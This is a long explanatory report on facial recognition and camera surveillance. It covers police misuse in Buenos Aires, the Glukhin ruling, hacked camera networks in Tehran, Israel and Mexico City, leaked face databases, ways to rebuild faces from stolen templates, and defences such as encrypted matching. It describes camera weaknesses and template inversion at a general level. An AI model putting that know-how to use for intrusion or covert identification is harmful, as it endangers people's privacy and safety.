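Between April 2019 and March 2022, the city's security ministry requested biometric data from RENAPER, the national identity registry, about 9.9 million times, although CONARC, the national database of fugitives, never held more than about 46,000 records. The first 9.4 million requests covered 7,087,359 different identity numbers, or nearly one Argentine in six. Biometric Update's *Argentine judge demands answers on how police got irregular biometrics access* reports that the ministry requested data on the president and vice president. El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA* also lists union and human rights leaders, judges and journalists.

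These figures do not mean that the cameras were looking for seven million people, since the gallery could hold only 100,000 faces. RENAPER counted every request from the ministry, including any ordinary identity checks, and did not record what each one was for. The ministry was still making about 6,400 requests a day in early 2022, more than a year after the last recorded use of the fugitive system, so many of the requests must have had some other purpose.

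The contents of the search engine are stronger evidence of misuse. In April 2022 a judge ordered the airport security police to seize the system's data, and a computer expert compared the files with CONARC. Of the 40,689 records in the engine, 8,045 had identity numbers that were not in CONARC. Another file, used for the daily update, had 7,414 such numbers. Liberatori added the two and concluded that the city had loaded data on 15,459 people without legal basis. The same person could be in both files, so the true number is between 8,045 and 15,459.

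The law made an exception only for people named in a separate court order, but the ministry's head of technology had told the court that he had never received such a request. Some of the extra records may have been old warrants, since the expert also found faults in how the system added and removed people. Others look like manual additions. Eighty-four entries had "Interpol" listed as their source, and some of their photographs had the watermark of Peru's civil register.

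The expert could not establish who had made the changes. Some accounts had names such as "Admin" and "Testing", and 17 had full administrator rights. Somebody had permanently deleted 356 people's records by hand, so nobody can now check why the system was searching for them. The expert also found that the system was used occasionally up to 12 December 2020, although officials said they had switched it off that April, when masks became compulsory.

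The minister, Marcelo D'Alessandro, gave the court examples of restraint. The ministry had not loaded a missing child's face, even after a provincial ombudsman and then a juvenile judge became involved, because it could find no legal way to do so. It had also turned down a request to run old photographs of unidentified suspects. Both accounts may be true, but they concern requests made through official channels, and there is no sign that the unexplained records came from such requests.

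### The rulings since 2022

Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022. In July the city's highest court removed him from the case and upheld the city's appeal against his order, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). Liberatori took over, and on 7 September she declared the launch unconstitutional because the city had started the system without the protections the law required. She did not find face search itself unlawful, and the city could restart the system once a committee of the city legislature and the ombudsman were able to supervise it.

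Neither the committee nor the ombudsman had been able to oversee the system before. The legislature had voted to create the committee, but more than a year later it still had no members. The ombudsman signed an agreement to audit the system in March 2020, weeks before the city suspended it. The ministry's own auditor had never examined it. A university agreed to examine it in 2021, but the city gave the court only the agreement and no final report.

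The appeal court upheld the ruling on 28 April 2023, according to CELS, a human rights organisation that had joined the case, in *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality of the use of the Fugitive Facial Recognition System* (2023). By February 2024 the city and its opponents still could not agree on how to audit the software, Biometric Update reported in *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*.

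The system was still suspended when Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) came out in August. In October, Abel reported that the courts had lifted the suspension on condition that auditors can examine the system. The parties were still discussing what kind of audit to hold, so the condition had not yet been met. The city wants a different supplier, and had reportedly already hired the American company Clearview AI. Police would load only the faces that judges request, instead of copying them automatically from CONARC. The ruling has had less effect elsewhere in Argentina, where Brodersen (2025), in *Reconocimiento facial*, found similar systems spreading in several provinces.

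### A cardboard figure in the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist named Kotov, whose case had caused a public outcry. Police monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of him on a public Telegram channel. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Glukhin said that police then used face search to identify him from screenshots of the channel, and collected recordings from the stations he had passed through. He said that several days later they used live facial recognition to find and arrest him in the metro.

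Moscow had equipped more than 3,000 street cameras with live facial recognition by September 2017, and it installed face-matching cameras in the metro the following spring. When the police arrested Glukhin, they told him that he was on a list of wanted people, according to *European Court of Human Rights*, a statement by the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19. A Russian court convicted him of failing to give notice of a solo demonstration, an administrative offence.

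### The European Court's reasoning

On 4 July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and to freedom of expression. It was the court's first judgment on facial recognition, according to Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*.

The judges first had to decide whether the police had used face search. Glukhin could not prove it, because Russian law did not require officers to record such searches or to let him see any record. The judges accepted his account because the police had identified him quickly and the government offered no other explanation.

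The European Convention requires any interference with private life to have a basis in law and to be necessary in a democratic society, which means that it must meet a pressing social need. The judges of the European Court of Human Rights strongly doubted that Russian law was precise enough, because it let the police process biometric data in connection with the administration of justice without limiting the offences or the people concerned. The case was clearer on necessity, since Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, and his offence was minor. The court called the processing of his data "particularly intrusive" in those circumstances, and held that live facial recognition needs the strongest justification of all.

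On freedom of expression, the judges held that Russia had not given good enough reasons for arresting and convicting one peaceful demonstrator. They also warned that such searches could discourage other people from speaking or assembling.

The judgment does not rule out police use of the technology. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, notes that the judges called it highly intrusive but not incompatible with fundamental rights. On her reading, police could still use it to search for protesters if they had detailed rules and safeguards against arbitrary use. The case therefore settles little about police forces with better rules. In April 2026, for example, London's High Court accepted the Met's policy partly because senior officers must weigh the effect on protest before each deployment.

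### Moscow's network after Russia left the court

Russia remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights until 16 September 2022, so the European Court of Human Rights could still rule on events in 2019. The judgment became final in October 2023, but a Russian law of June 2022 had already barred the authorities from carrying out the court's judgments that took effect after 15 March 2022. People found by Moscow's cameras today cannot take a case to the court. The ruling matters more in countries still bound by the Convention, including Hungary, where a 2025 law lets police use face search against people at banned gatherings.

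Moscow's police also used facial recognition against people other than Glukhin. In March 2023, Reuters reported on a review of more than 2,000 Russian court cases, which showed that the technology had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. After the invasion of Ukraine, police also used it to detain people on their way to demonstrations. In April 2023, Moscow's military commissar said that the city's cameras would help to find men avoiding conscription, but his announcement does not show how many were found.

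### Why a more accurate program would not have helped

A better program makes an improper search more likely to succeed. In NIST's video tests on an open concourse, the best program of 2015 missed 35 per cent of the people it should have found, and the best of 2024 missed 5 per cent. If police put a peaceful protester on the watchlist and he passes two such cameras, both would miss him about one time in eight with the older program and about one time in 400 with the newer one, assuming the misses are independent.

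More accurate programs also make improper searches easier. When most alerts are wrong, each search wastes officers' time, so police are likely to save the system for serious cases. Reliable alerts let police trace someone over an unannounced protest with little effort.

A better program would not have helped the man at Retiro station either. It would have been more likely to recognise him, so the police would have stopped him more often for somebody else's warrant. The city would still have had no false positives to report, because the program would have matched his face correctly.

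### Does face search keep people away from protests?

The European Court treated deterrence as a likely harm without measuring it. Amnesty International studied it in Buenos Aires by interviewing 21 residents between October and December 2025, 13 individually and eight in groups. They included journalists, students, pensioners and human rights activists. The interviewers asked 14 open questions about whether people avoided protests, censored themselves or trusted others less because of surveillance. They took this approach from a 2024 study in Uganda and Zimbabwe by Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues.

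Interviews like these can show how fear changes behaviour, for example whether people stay at home or avoid a friend they think the police are watching. They cannot measure the size of the effect, and the sample was not meant to represent the city. Amnesty wanted to interview people who had protested near the National Congress, so it was unlikely to include anyone whom surveillance had kept away altogether. Four of the interviewees were volunteers in Amnesty's own youth group. The fugitive system was also suspended at the time, so any fear the interviewees described was of surveillance in general. That fear may still be reasonable, since the city will not say where its cameras are and Amnesty had to map those around the Congress from Google street photographs.

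People's answers about what they would do may also differ from what they do. Someone who dislikes the cameras may say, as a form of protest, that they would stay away from a march, and then attend. A committed activist may deny being afraid but go to fewer marches. These errors go in opposite directions, so researchers cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from the answers.

Counting the people who attend would give better evidence, but it requires a great many protests. If turnout at similar demonstrations typically varies by 30 per cent and cameras reduce it by 10 per cent, researchers would need about 140 demonstrations with cameras and 140 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A drop of 10 per cent could therefore easily go unnoticed in any one city, and the lack of a measured effect is weak evidence that there is none. Assigning cameras to demonstrations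 at random would also mean deliberately deterring some people from lawful protest.

### Which controls would have caught the misuse

The three most commonly proposed controls are a logged reason for every search, an outside audit, and a gallery legally restricted to certain people. They guard against different kinds of misuse.

| Misuse | Logged reasons | Outside audit | Gallery closed by law |
|---|---|---|---|
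| Stops over another person's warrant | No, the warrant looks valid | Yes, if auditors compare the list with court files | No, the person is on the list |
| At least 8,045 people in the engine but not on the list | Yes, there is no court order to enter | Yes, by comparing two files | Only if the software enforces it |
| Photographs of about seven million people | Yes, if RENAPER refuses requests without a reason | Yes, from the totals alone | No, it restricts the engine and not the register |
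| 356 deleted records | Yes, if nobody can edit the log | Only if a copy survives | No |
| The search for Glukhin | It would have given him proof | Only if the auditor could defy the police | Yes, if it allowed only serious crimes |

Buenos Aires already had a legal limit on whose faces could be in the gallery. A 2019 ministry resolution allowed only people listed in CONARC or named in court orders, and the legislature repeated the limit in 2020. But the software accepted any record that an administrator entered. A program could enforce the rule by rejecting every face without an active warrant number. The city has since written a procedure, described in *Gestión de la Herramienta del Sistema de Identificación de Prófugos (SIP)* (Gobierno de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires, 2023), under which officials check each court order before adding anyone. That would prevent records from being added by mistake,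 but it would not stop an official from adding one deliberately.

The type of audit also matters, and Abel describes three under discussion in the Buenos Aires case. In the simplest, auditors feed faces to the program and check the results for bias without examining how it works. In the second, they examine the data and its effect on privacy, and in the third, they take the software apart and test each piece. The first would measure whether the system makes more mistakes with some groups than others, which nobody has yet tested. It could not detect that the gallery contained people no court was looking for, because the program would match their faces as well as anyone else's. Finding them required the second kind of audit and a judge who could send police to seize the files.

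## Tehran's hacked traffic cameras

Audits and logged reasons can restrain a camera network's operators, but not a foreign intelligence service that has hacked it. On 28 February 2026, in the opening attack of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in his compound in Tehran. Two days later the Financial Times reported that Israel had been watching Tehran through the city's traffic cameras for years.

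### Where the bodyguards parked

Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and was sending encrypted pictures to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel (*Years of surveillance, minutes of execution*, reprinted in The Irish Times, 2026). One camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials liked to park their own cars when they came to work near Pasteur Street, where Khamenei had his offices.

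Algorithms then compiled a file on each guard, listing his address, hours of duty, route to work and the official he usually protected. Intelligence officers call this a "pattern of life". The movements of guards and drivers can reveal where an official is, even if he keeps his schedule secret.

Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that for much of the previous year they had monitored the almost weekly gatherings of Khamenei and his closest advisers. By that account, the strike resulted from long observation of a routine rather than a single breakthrough.

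### Unnamed officials and hundreds of other sources

Everything known about the guards and their cars comes from anonymous sources. In *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation, Kang and Mednick (2026) quote an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation, who gave much the same account. Because both are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether they also spoke to the Financial Times, and the AP report may add little independent confirmation. Officials might also have reasons to exaggerate the cameras' role, since the story draws attention away from informants and makes Iran distrust its own equipment.

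Other evidence makes the break-in plausible. In 2022 a group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran and published gigabytes of footage and internal data. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, warned publicly that Israel controlled the cameras at the city's intersections. According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel had used them in June 2025 to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

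It is harder to judge how much the cameras contributed to Khamenei's death. The Financial Times described them as one of hundreds of streams of intelligence. Israel had also penetrated the mobile phone networks, and the CIA had a human source. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the CIA told Israel Khamenei would be in his compound that Saturday morning, when other senior leaders were also due to meet there. That information set the time of the attack.

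The cameras and phones seem to have served mainly to confirm that officials were heading to the meeting on schedule. Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm that a target is where the bombs will fall. Khamenei was not in either of his two bunkers, which Israeli bombs could not have reached. Israel might therefore have carried out the strike without the cameras, though with less certainty about who was in the building.

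### No report of face matching

Neither the Financial Times nor the Associated Press reported that Israel ran face matching on the Tehran footage. The tasks they describe, such as learning when a guard works and whom he drives, don't require it. Amit Assa, a former official of Israel's domestic security service, told Kang and Mednick that seeing a person's face on a screen in the command centre helps officers decide whether to strike. Officers can do that by looking at the picture, without face matching. Israel may have used face matching as well, but these accounts contain no evidence of it.

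In June 2026 the Financial Times described a different tool, which searches video by text. An officer types a description, such as two men handing over a bag or a car that has driven past the same spot several times, and the program finds matching moments in thousands of hours of footage, according to The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). Programs of this kind typically learn from captioned pictures or video to turn a clip and a sentence describing it into similar lists of numbers. The search then compares the lists, much as a face search compares templates.

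A face search needs a photograph of the person, but a text search needs only an idea of what the person might do. Rules that cover only face search would not restrict text search. Rotem Abeles, a co-founder of Airis, which sells such a system, said AI had cut this sort of work from days to minutes within a year.

The tools still fail against people who take simple precautions. Israel spent a year looking for Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader behind the attacks of October 2023, and tried to identify him in crowds by his long stride. It killed him in what the military called a chance encounter. He was not recognised in drone footage of his last moments because he was wearing goggles and a scarf.

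### What linked cameras reveal

An intruder who reaches the control system of a camera network gets the same access as its operators, including any recordings and search tools. This access is valuable because the cameras are linked. A single camera may show a grey car passing a junction at 7.40 in the morning, but not where it came from or where it is going.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 cars pass that junction between seven and eight. If one in 20 of them also passes a second camera across town at the right time, 100 candidates remain. A third camera cuts them to about five, and a fourth probably leaves only the car the intruder is following. The four cameras show its route, even if none can read a number plate clearly.

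Following people for longer reveals as much as following them farther. A single journey could be an errand, but the same journey on 20 working days is a commute, and a change on the twenty-first day may mean something unusual is happening. An Israeli intelligence official told the Financial Times that when you know a place that well, "you notice a single thing that's out of place". Rules on deleting footage don't stop an intruder from building up such a record. Hong Kong's police keep video for at most 31 days, but an intruder who copied it as it arrived could keep it for ever.

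Iran had built much of this network to watch its own people. It installed tens of thousands of cameras in the capital in response to waves of protest, Kang and Mednick report, and uses facial recognition on metro cameras to identify women not wearing the compulsory headscarf. Berman describes the cameras as part of a state apparatus believed to help the authorities identify and pursue protesters and opponents.

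During the protests of December 2025, Iran's government put up new cameras to monitor the crowds. A regional official told the Financial Times that Israel hacked the feeds in real time and used them to learn who belonged to the Basij, a paramilitary force that the government uses for security. According to the official, Israel could then identify Basij members at the checkpoints they set up in March, even though many had stopped wearing their usual camouflage jackets. This also required other data, including car registrations and drone footage.

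### Russia switches off its leaders' cameras

After Khamenei's death, Russia's security services shut down parts of a special camera system that protects Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. The services turned those parts back on only after engineers had inspected the system and tried to isolate it from the internet. Putin's spokesman did not respond to the newspaper.

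On 26 May Alexander Bortnikov, the head of Russia's FSB security service, told regional security chiefs that Iran's enemies had located its leaders partly through "backdoors" in the software of Tehran's video surveillance. His statement is on the record, unlike the Israeli accounts, but he did not explain how he knew.

The system that protects Putin is separate from the network of nearly 300,000 cameras that watch Moscow's residents, which police have used against protesters. Even if the smaller system is sealed, the city's cameras can still film a convoy on the street. A Ukrainian hacker told the newspaper that people still regularly hack cameras in Moscow, even around the Kremlin, but would not say whether Ukraine could analyse the footage on a large scale.

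### A chicken farm near the Lebanese border

Hackers also broke into more than 250 cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported on 11 October 2026. Some of the cameras were near strategic sites, major roads and places where security forces operate. Israel's National Cyber Directorate confirmed the findings to the news site Walla, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026).

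The Russian-language site reports that specialists suspect a hostile state but have not established who was responsible. A Korean summary of the same investigation, *軍 헬기 위치까지 추적"⋯전쟁 정보망 된 민간 CCTV* (정, 2026), blames groups linked to Iran and places all the break-ins in 2026. The timing of other attempts also points towards Iran. ASIS International reports that security researchers saw a wave of them on 14 January, when Iran feared an American or Israeli attack and closed its airspace.

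One of the hacked cameras overlooked a chicken coop in northern Israel. The farmer called the directorate after noticing that the language of the camera's app had changed to Arabic. The directorate found that the camera also showed Israeli security activity near the Lebanese border, and helped him secure it and point it elsewhere, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*. The hack would have been harder to notice if the language hadn't changed, so the 250 known cases are probably a minimum.

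The directorate's head, Yossi Karadi, has also said that Iranian hackers had access to a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before an Iranian missile hit the institute in June 2025. No evidence shows that the pictures guided the missile. Iran may have used them to assess the damage, and the Financial Times reported that it used hacked cameras in Jerusalem for that purpose during the same war.

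The Israeli cases seem to involve individual cameras with many different owners. Breaking into them one by one gives scattered views that help near a border or a target but are poor for following someone across a city. In Tehran, Israel reportedly had access to nearly the whole traffic camera network.

### A cartel in Mexico City

Criminal groups, as well as states, can follow somebody through a city's cameras. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes an incident from 2018, when the FBI was working on the case of the drug trafficker El Chapo. Somebody connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The person said the hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City, picked out an FBI official, and used the official's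 phone number to obtain their call records and location.

The FBI also said that the hacker had used Mexico City's camera system to follow the official and identify the people they met. The FBI agent on the case said that the cartel used the information to intimidate, and sometimes kill, potential sources and witnesses. These claims come only from one informant and the FBI. The inspector general relays them in a few sentences of a heavily censored document and doesn't explain how the hacker got into the cameras.

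The case shows that cameras and phones are more dangerous together, because a phone's location shows where someone is and a camera can show who is with them. The inspector general also cites a 2015 finding from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that four card transactions were enough to identify the cardholder 90 per cent of the time. Like a card transaction, a camera sighting records a place and a time, so a handful of sightings might also be enough to identify someone.

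### Why the cameras are easy to enter

Israel's cyber directorate lists weak passwords, outdated software and direct exposure to the internet as common weaknesses. Many owners never change the camera's default password or install updates. Paul Marrapese, a security engineer, told Kang and Mednick that a 2026 scan had found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds worldwide, almost 2,000 of them in Iran.

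Care alone can't reliably protect a city network because it has so many cameras. Hong Kong plans 60,000. If technicians forgot to change the password on only one in 10,000, they would miss about six cameras, and the chance that they missed none would be about one in 400.

Closed networks are harder to enter but often unprotected inside. Matt Brown, a security researcher who suspects that Tehran's cameras were on a private network, told Scientific American (*The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*) that the designers of such networks almost assume no intruder will get in, and so may not require passwords on the cameras. Some cameras also send a digital representation of each face along with the video, so an intruder would also get data that can be used for a face search. The same danger arises when a company leaks its stored faces.

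Suppliers are another weakness, because a maker or an intelligence service could build hidden access into a camera before it reaches the city. Iran had few choices, since sanctions restrict what it can buy and much of its software is pirated. A study by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, found that at least eight Chinese companies had supplied it with cameras and face recognition, according to Noon Post. Ukraine also relied on Chinese suppliers. Two of them, Hikvision and Dahua, accounted for 74 per cent of the cameras and software monitoring public places in Kyiv, Radio Free Europe found, according to the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

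### What the defences leave open

Israel's cyber directorate advises camera owners to change passwords and update software. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, recommends that cameras not be directly reachable from the internet and that users connect through a protected gateway. The table also lists splitting up the network and restricting suppliers.

| Weakness | Defence | What it leaves open |
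|---|---|---|
| Default or weak passwords | Give every device a strong password of its own | Stolen passwords, and staff who share them |
| Outdated software | Install updates promptly | Flaws that the maker has not found, and old cameras that no longer receive updates |
| Exposure to the internet | Put cameras on a private network behind a gateway | Insiders, and anyone who gets through the gateway |
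| Central access to every feed | Split the network, limit each account and log its use | Administrators who need to reach everything |
| Untrusted suppliers | Ban or inspect their equipment | Flaws in the replacements, and parts from the same makers under other names |

Bans on suppliers are the most visible of these measures. India's government set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for banning Chinese cameras. A ban removes one possible route for a foreign government, but cameras still need to be protected with passwords. The brand can also mislead buyers about who made a camera. Marrapese found serious flaws in millions of devices that were sold by dozens of brands but built by only a few Chinese manufacturers using shared software.

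Since 2022 Ukraine's authorities have found about 40,000 risky cameras and either secured them or cut off access, 정 reports. That works only for cameras the authorities know about, and a shop or a household can install another the next day. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, told Kang and Mednick that there was also a limit to how far anyone could patch such weaknesses in the Middle East, and called the effort "a whack-a-mole".

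Guidance for American police assumes that adversaries will keep access to some cameras. Five months after the inspector general's audit, MS-ISAC's *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025), written for state and local forces, recommended stricter cybersecurity, policies on phones and radios, advice on officers' online habits, and programmes to counter surveillance. Officers can leave a phone behind or vary their route, but the informants they meet may not have been trained to do the same.

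Russia's engineers tried to seal a network off, but a single insider can compromise a closed system, and the staff who maintain a city's cameras need access to them every day. Keeping less footage would limit what an insider could copy from the archive, but it would also give detectives less to search.

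## The SenseNets leak and what a stolen face template reveals

In February 2019, Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher who co-founded the non-profit GDI Foundation, revealed that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese face recognition company SenseNets without a password. The database held records on more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang, a region in China's far west. Activists, scholars and United Nations specialists have condemned mass detentions there of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups.

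### Mosque, hotel, internet cafe

The records included names, identity card numbers, home addresses, dates of birth, employers and photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Security researcher finds facial recognition company left database exposed online without authentication*. They also showed where people had been, with about 6.7 million locations recorded in 24 hours and labels such as "mosque", "hotel" and "internet cafe", according to South China Morning Post's *China data leak exposes vast hi-tech surveillance operation in Xinjiang*, which carries a Reuters report. That is more than two sightings for each person on file. Packet Storm's *Chinese facial recognition company left database of people's locations exposed*, a copy of a CNET report, reports 1,039 tracking devices, which works out to an average of about 6,500 sightings per device.

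Gevers said that anyone visiting the database also had full administrative rights and could "create, read, update and delete anything". If the police relied on this data, an intruder could have deleted the records of someone the police were following, or changed an innocent person's records to place them at a crime scene.

SenseNets made no public comment. Its website went offline, and an anonymous source told the Chinese news site Caixin that the company was investigating internally, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition company SenseNets silent following data leak*. The same article reports that the GDI Foundation warned the company in July 2018 and got no answer. CNET instead reports that Gevers found the database only in February, after it had been open since July. In both accounts, the data was exposed for about seven months. Taipei Times (2019) reports that the database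 became inaccessible after Gevers told the company about the leak.

### Police face data since 2024

In May 2024 a hacker using the name Valerie broke into the face search portal of the police in Tamil Nadu, a state in southern India. DT Next's *Tamil Nadu police's facial recognition software portal breached* reports that the portal held more than six million records with names, pictures and case numbers. The hacker posted the results of a search that a constable in Chennai had run. The News Minute's *TN police facial recognition portal hacked personal data of 50k people leaked* reports that the leak affected nearly 50,000 people, including police officers, and that their details were on sale for two or three dollars. The larger figure may be the whole database and the smaller one the part the hacker took.

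A leak in 2026 exposed the workings of a police tracking system as well as its data. In *Sharp Eyes*, a researcher who publishes as NetAskari reports finding an unsecured dashboard built for the police of Zhangjiakou, a Chinese city that co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics. It had entries for nearly 12,000 people, including more than 300 foreign journalists, according to OODA Loop's *How China keeps tabs on foreigners*, which quotes The New York Times. The journalists' pictures came from their visa applications in Beijing, and the researcher found his own file in the dashboard.

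The dashboard was a test version without a live data feed. Some of its contents were obviously filler, such as a "risk level" of 63 per cent for every person, but the photographs were real. Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, reports that the dashboard also took in pictures from face recognition gates at local ski resorts, and had mapped the movements of the researcher's acquaintances who had recently skied there. Skiers are unlikely to expect a picture taken at a lift gate to reach the police, or a stranger who finds the dashboard.

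Private collections leak too. In 2026 the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found about nine million image files, unencrypted and without password protection, linked to ClarityCheck, a service that looks people up from a photograph. "The face itself is the identifying characteristic and is used as a search key," he said, according to Information Security Buzz. Reports of a breach sometimes go beyond the evidence. TNW's *ShinyHunters published 45GB of Madison Square Garden data* says that a June 2026 theft from the New York venue's owner included face recognition logs, but Have I Been Pwned's *Madison Square Garden Sports Data Breach* lists no face data in what the thieves published.

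### Why a template can't be reset

Most of these leaks exposed photographs, which are worse to lose than templates. A thief can run a photograph through any face recognition program, but a template is useful mainly to someone who has the program that made it.

A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can practically unscramble, and compares it with the hash of whatever the user types. This works because the user types exactly the same characters every time. Two photographs of one face produce slightly different templates, and even the smallest difference would change the hash completely. An ordinary face search system therefore needs the real templates available whenever it compares them, so anyone who breaks in can get them too.

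The second difference is that people can't change their faces. The operator can switch to a new program and compute new templates, but the thief's copy of the old templates will still work with the old program. If a shopping mall and a police force use the same version of the same program, a thief with both sets of templates can also find the people who appear in both, without a name or a photograph. Templates for 2.5 million people take up only about 5 gigabytes, so they are easy to steal.

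A template also reveals more than a person's identity. In 2020, Philipp Terhörst and colleagues tried to predict 113 personal characteristics from templates alone and succeeded with 74, including age, hairstyle and beard.

### From 512 numbers back to a face

A cropped face image of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours contains 37,632 numbers, but its template has only 512, too few to recover the exact photograph. An attacker doesn't need the exact photograph, because many different pictures would produce nearly the same template, and any realistic one is likely to show somebody who looks like the victim.

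*SlerpFace* (2024) describes three ways to find such a picture. An attacker can submit their own photographs to the face program, collect the templates, and train a second network to turn templates back into pictures. They can also generate a face, score it against the victim's record, and keep adjusting it to raise the score. The newest way is to give the template to a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, as in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026).

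The first two need some access to the program that made the templates, or to its scores. A thief who has only the templates and doesn't know which program made them has a much harder task. But suppliers sell the same program to many customers, and an operator's limits on the number of queries may not stop attackers for long. *GMoE-FTI* (2026) cites a 2026 method designed for attackers who can make only a few queries.

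Researchers usually test a face rebuilt from a template by checking whether a face program accepts it as the same person. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018), Guangcan Mai and colleagues rebuilt faces without knowing how the program's network worked inside. At a threshold that would let through one stranger in 1,000, the program accepted 95 per cent of the rebuilt pictures when it compared them with the original photographs, but only 58 per cent when it compared them with a different photograph of the same person. The second figure matters more to somebody who wants to use the picture with other databases, because those will hold different photographs.

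*Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) uses a small network to translate a face program's templates into the form that an existing face generator accepts, so each program doesn't need its own generator. In experiments with several face programs and three collections of photographs, the more accurate programs were more vulnerable, presumably because a template that separates people better also carries more information about each face. If so, the accuracy gains in NIST's tests have made stolen templates more revealing. Every method succeeded less often when the reconstructed picture was tested on a different program, so part of what the attacks reproduce is specific to one program and not to the person.

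High success rates also depend on an easy test. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) avoids one weakness by always using a different program as the judge, but its thresholds are low. They are similarity scores of 0.105 for one judge and 0.111 for the other, the points where each program wrongly accepts strangers about as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Two lists of 512 random numbers would reach 0.105 about once in 115 tries. At that rate, a random list would match nearly 90 people on a watchlist of 10,000. A rebuilt face that passes may resemble the real person as a close relative would and still never trigger a police alert.

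A face reconstructed from a stolen template can compromise the victim's privacy even if it is only a resemblance. Someone who knows the victim might recognise the picture, or a thief could submit it to a face search website and get a name. Hong Kong's police keep facial recognition data for months after they delete the video. If that data includes templates, the faces may still be recoverable after the video is deleted.

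### Deleting unmatched faces at once

The easiest way to protect face data from theft is not to keep it. London's Metropolitan Police delete the data for every face that doesn't match their watchlist, which is more than 99.9 per cent of those they scan. Deleting it doesn't make the system less accurate or slower, but it means the police can't go back and search the crowd after a crime.

A thief could still take the watchlist, or copy faces as they arrive. Deletion is also a setting, which the operator can change.

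Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2021), in *Intelligent Frame Selection as a Privacy-Friendlier Alternative to Face Recognition*, propose storing pictures of passers-by for possible later searches instead of running face recognition on everyone. The camera picks the clearest picture of each person, encrypts it and deletes it after a fixed period. Nobody can open the pictures or compute templates from them without legal authorisation. The researchers acknowledge that the system can't spot wanted people as they pass, and suggest it for low-risk places where live face search would be disproportionate.

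Their scheme also can't identify anyone before decryption, so finding one suspect among 50,000 people at a station means decrypting 50,000 pictures, and a judge would be authorising a search of the whole crowd.

### Matching templates that stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption would let a system compare the crowd's face templates without decrypting them. A computer can add and multiply the encrypted numbers to produce an encrypted answer, which only the holder of the key can read. This suits face search because comparing two templates takes only multiplication and addition. A thief who copied the encrypted gallery without the key would learn nothing about the faces.

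The main drawback of matching encrypted templates is that it is slow. In *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2018), Vishnu Boddeti compared encrypted templates of 512 numbers with little loss of accuracy. Each template took up 16 kilobytes, eight times the usual size, and each comparison took a hundredth of a second. At that speed, checking 50,000 passers-by against a list of 10,000, one pair at a time, would take 58 days.

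Later work removed most of that obstacle. *HERS* (2020), by Joshua Engelsma, Anil Jain and Boddeti, shortened the templates, processed many at once and searched an encrypted gallery of 100 million in 500 seconds. If the time falls in proportion to the list, checking the same 50,000 people would take about 42 minutes. A city could do that for a few busy sites, though an unencrypted search would be far faster.

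Somebody must still hold the key and decrypt the scores to learn whether there is a match. If the system shows exact scores to its users, one of them could use the adjust-and-compare method to rebuild a face without seeing a template. Reporting only whether a score passed the threshold would make this much harder. Encryption also does not prevent improper searches by people who are allowed to search. Moscow's police could have found Nikolay Glukhin, the man with the cardboard figure, just as easily in an encrypted gallery.

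### Templates that can be cancelled

Another approach is to scramble every template with a secret key and compare only the scrambled versions. After a theft, the operator scrambles the gallery again with a new key, so the stolen copy no longer works with the system. The simplest method is to rotate all the templates in the same direction by the same amount. The angles between them stay the same, and so does every similarity score, so the search loses no accuracy.

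However, a rotation is weak protection if the same one is used for everybody. A thief who has about 512 templates in both plain and rotated form can calculate the key with school-level algebra. If a leak includes photographs alongside the records, as in Xinjiang, anyone with a copy of the face recognition program could produce the plain versions from the photographs.

Giving each person their own key is safer, and it works for a phone, which only checks for its owner's face. A street camera compares each passer-by with everyone on a list, so it would have to scramble the passer-by's template separately with each listed person's key. With a full rotation, that takes 512 times as many multiplications as an ordinary comparison.

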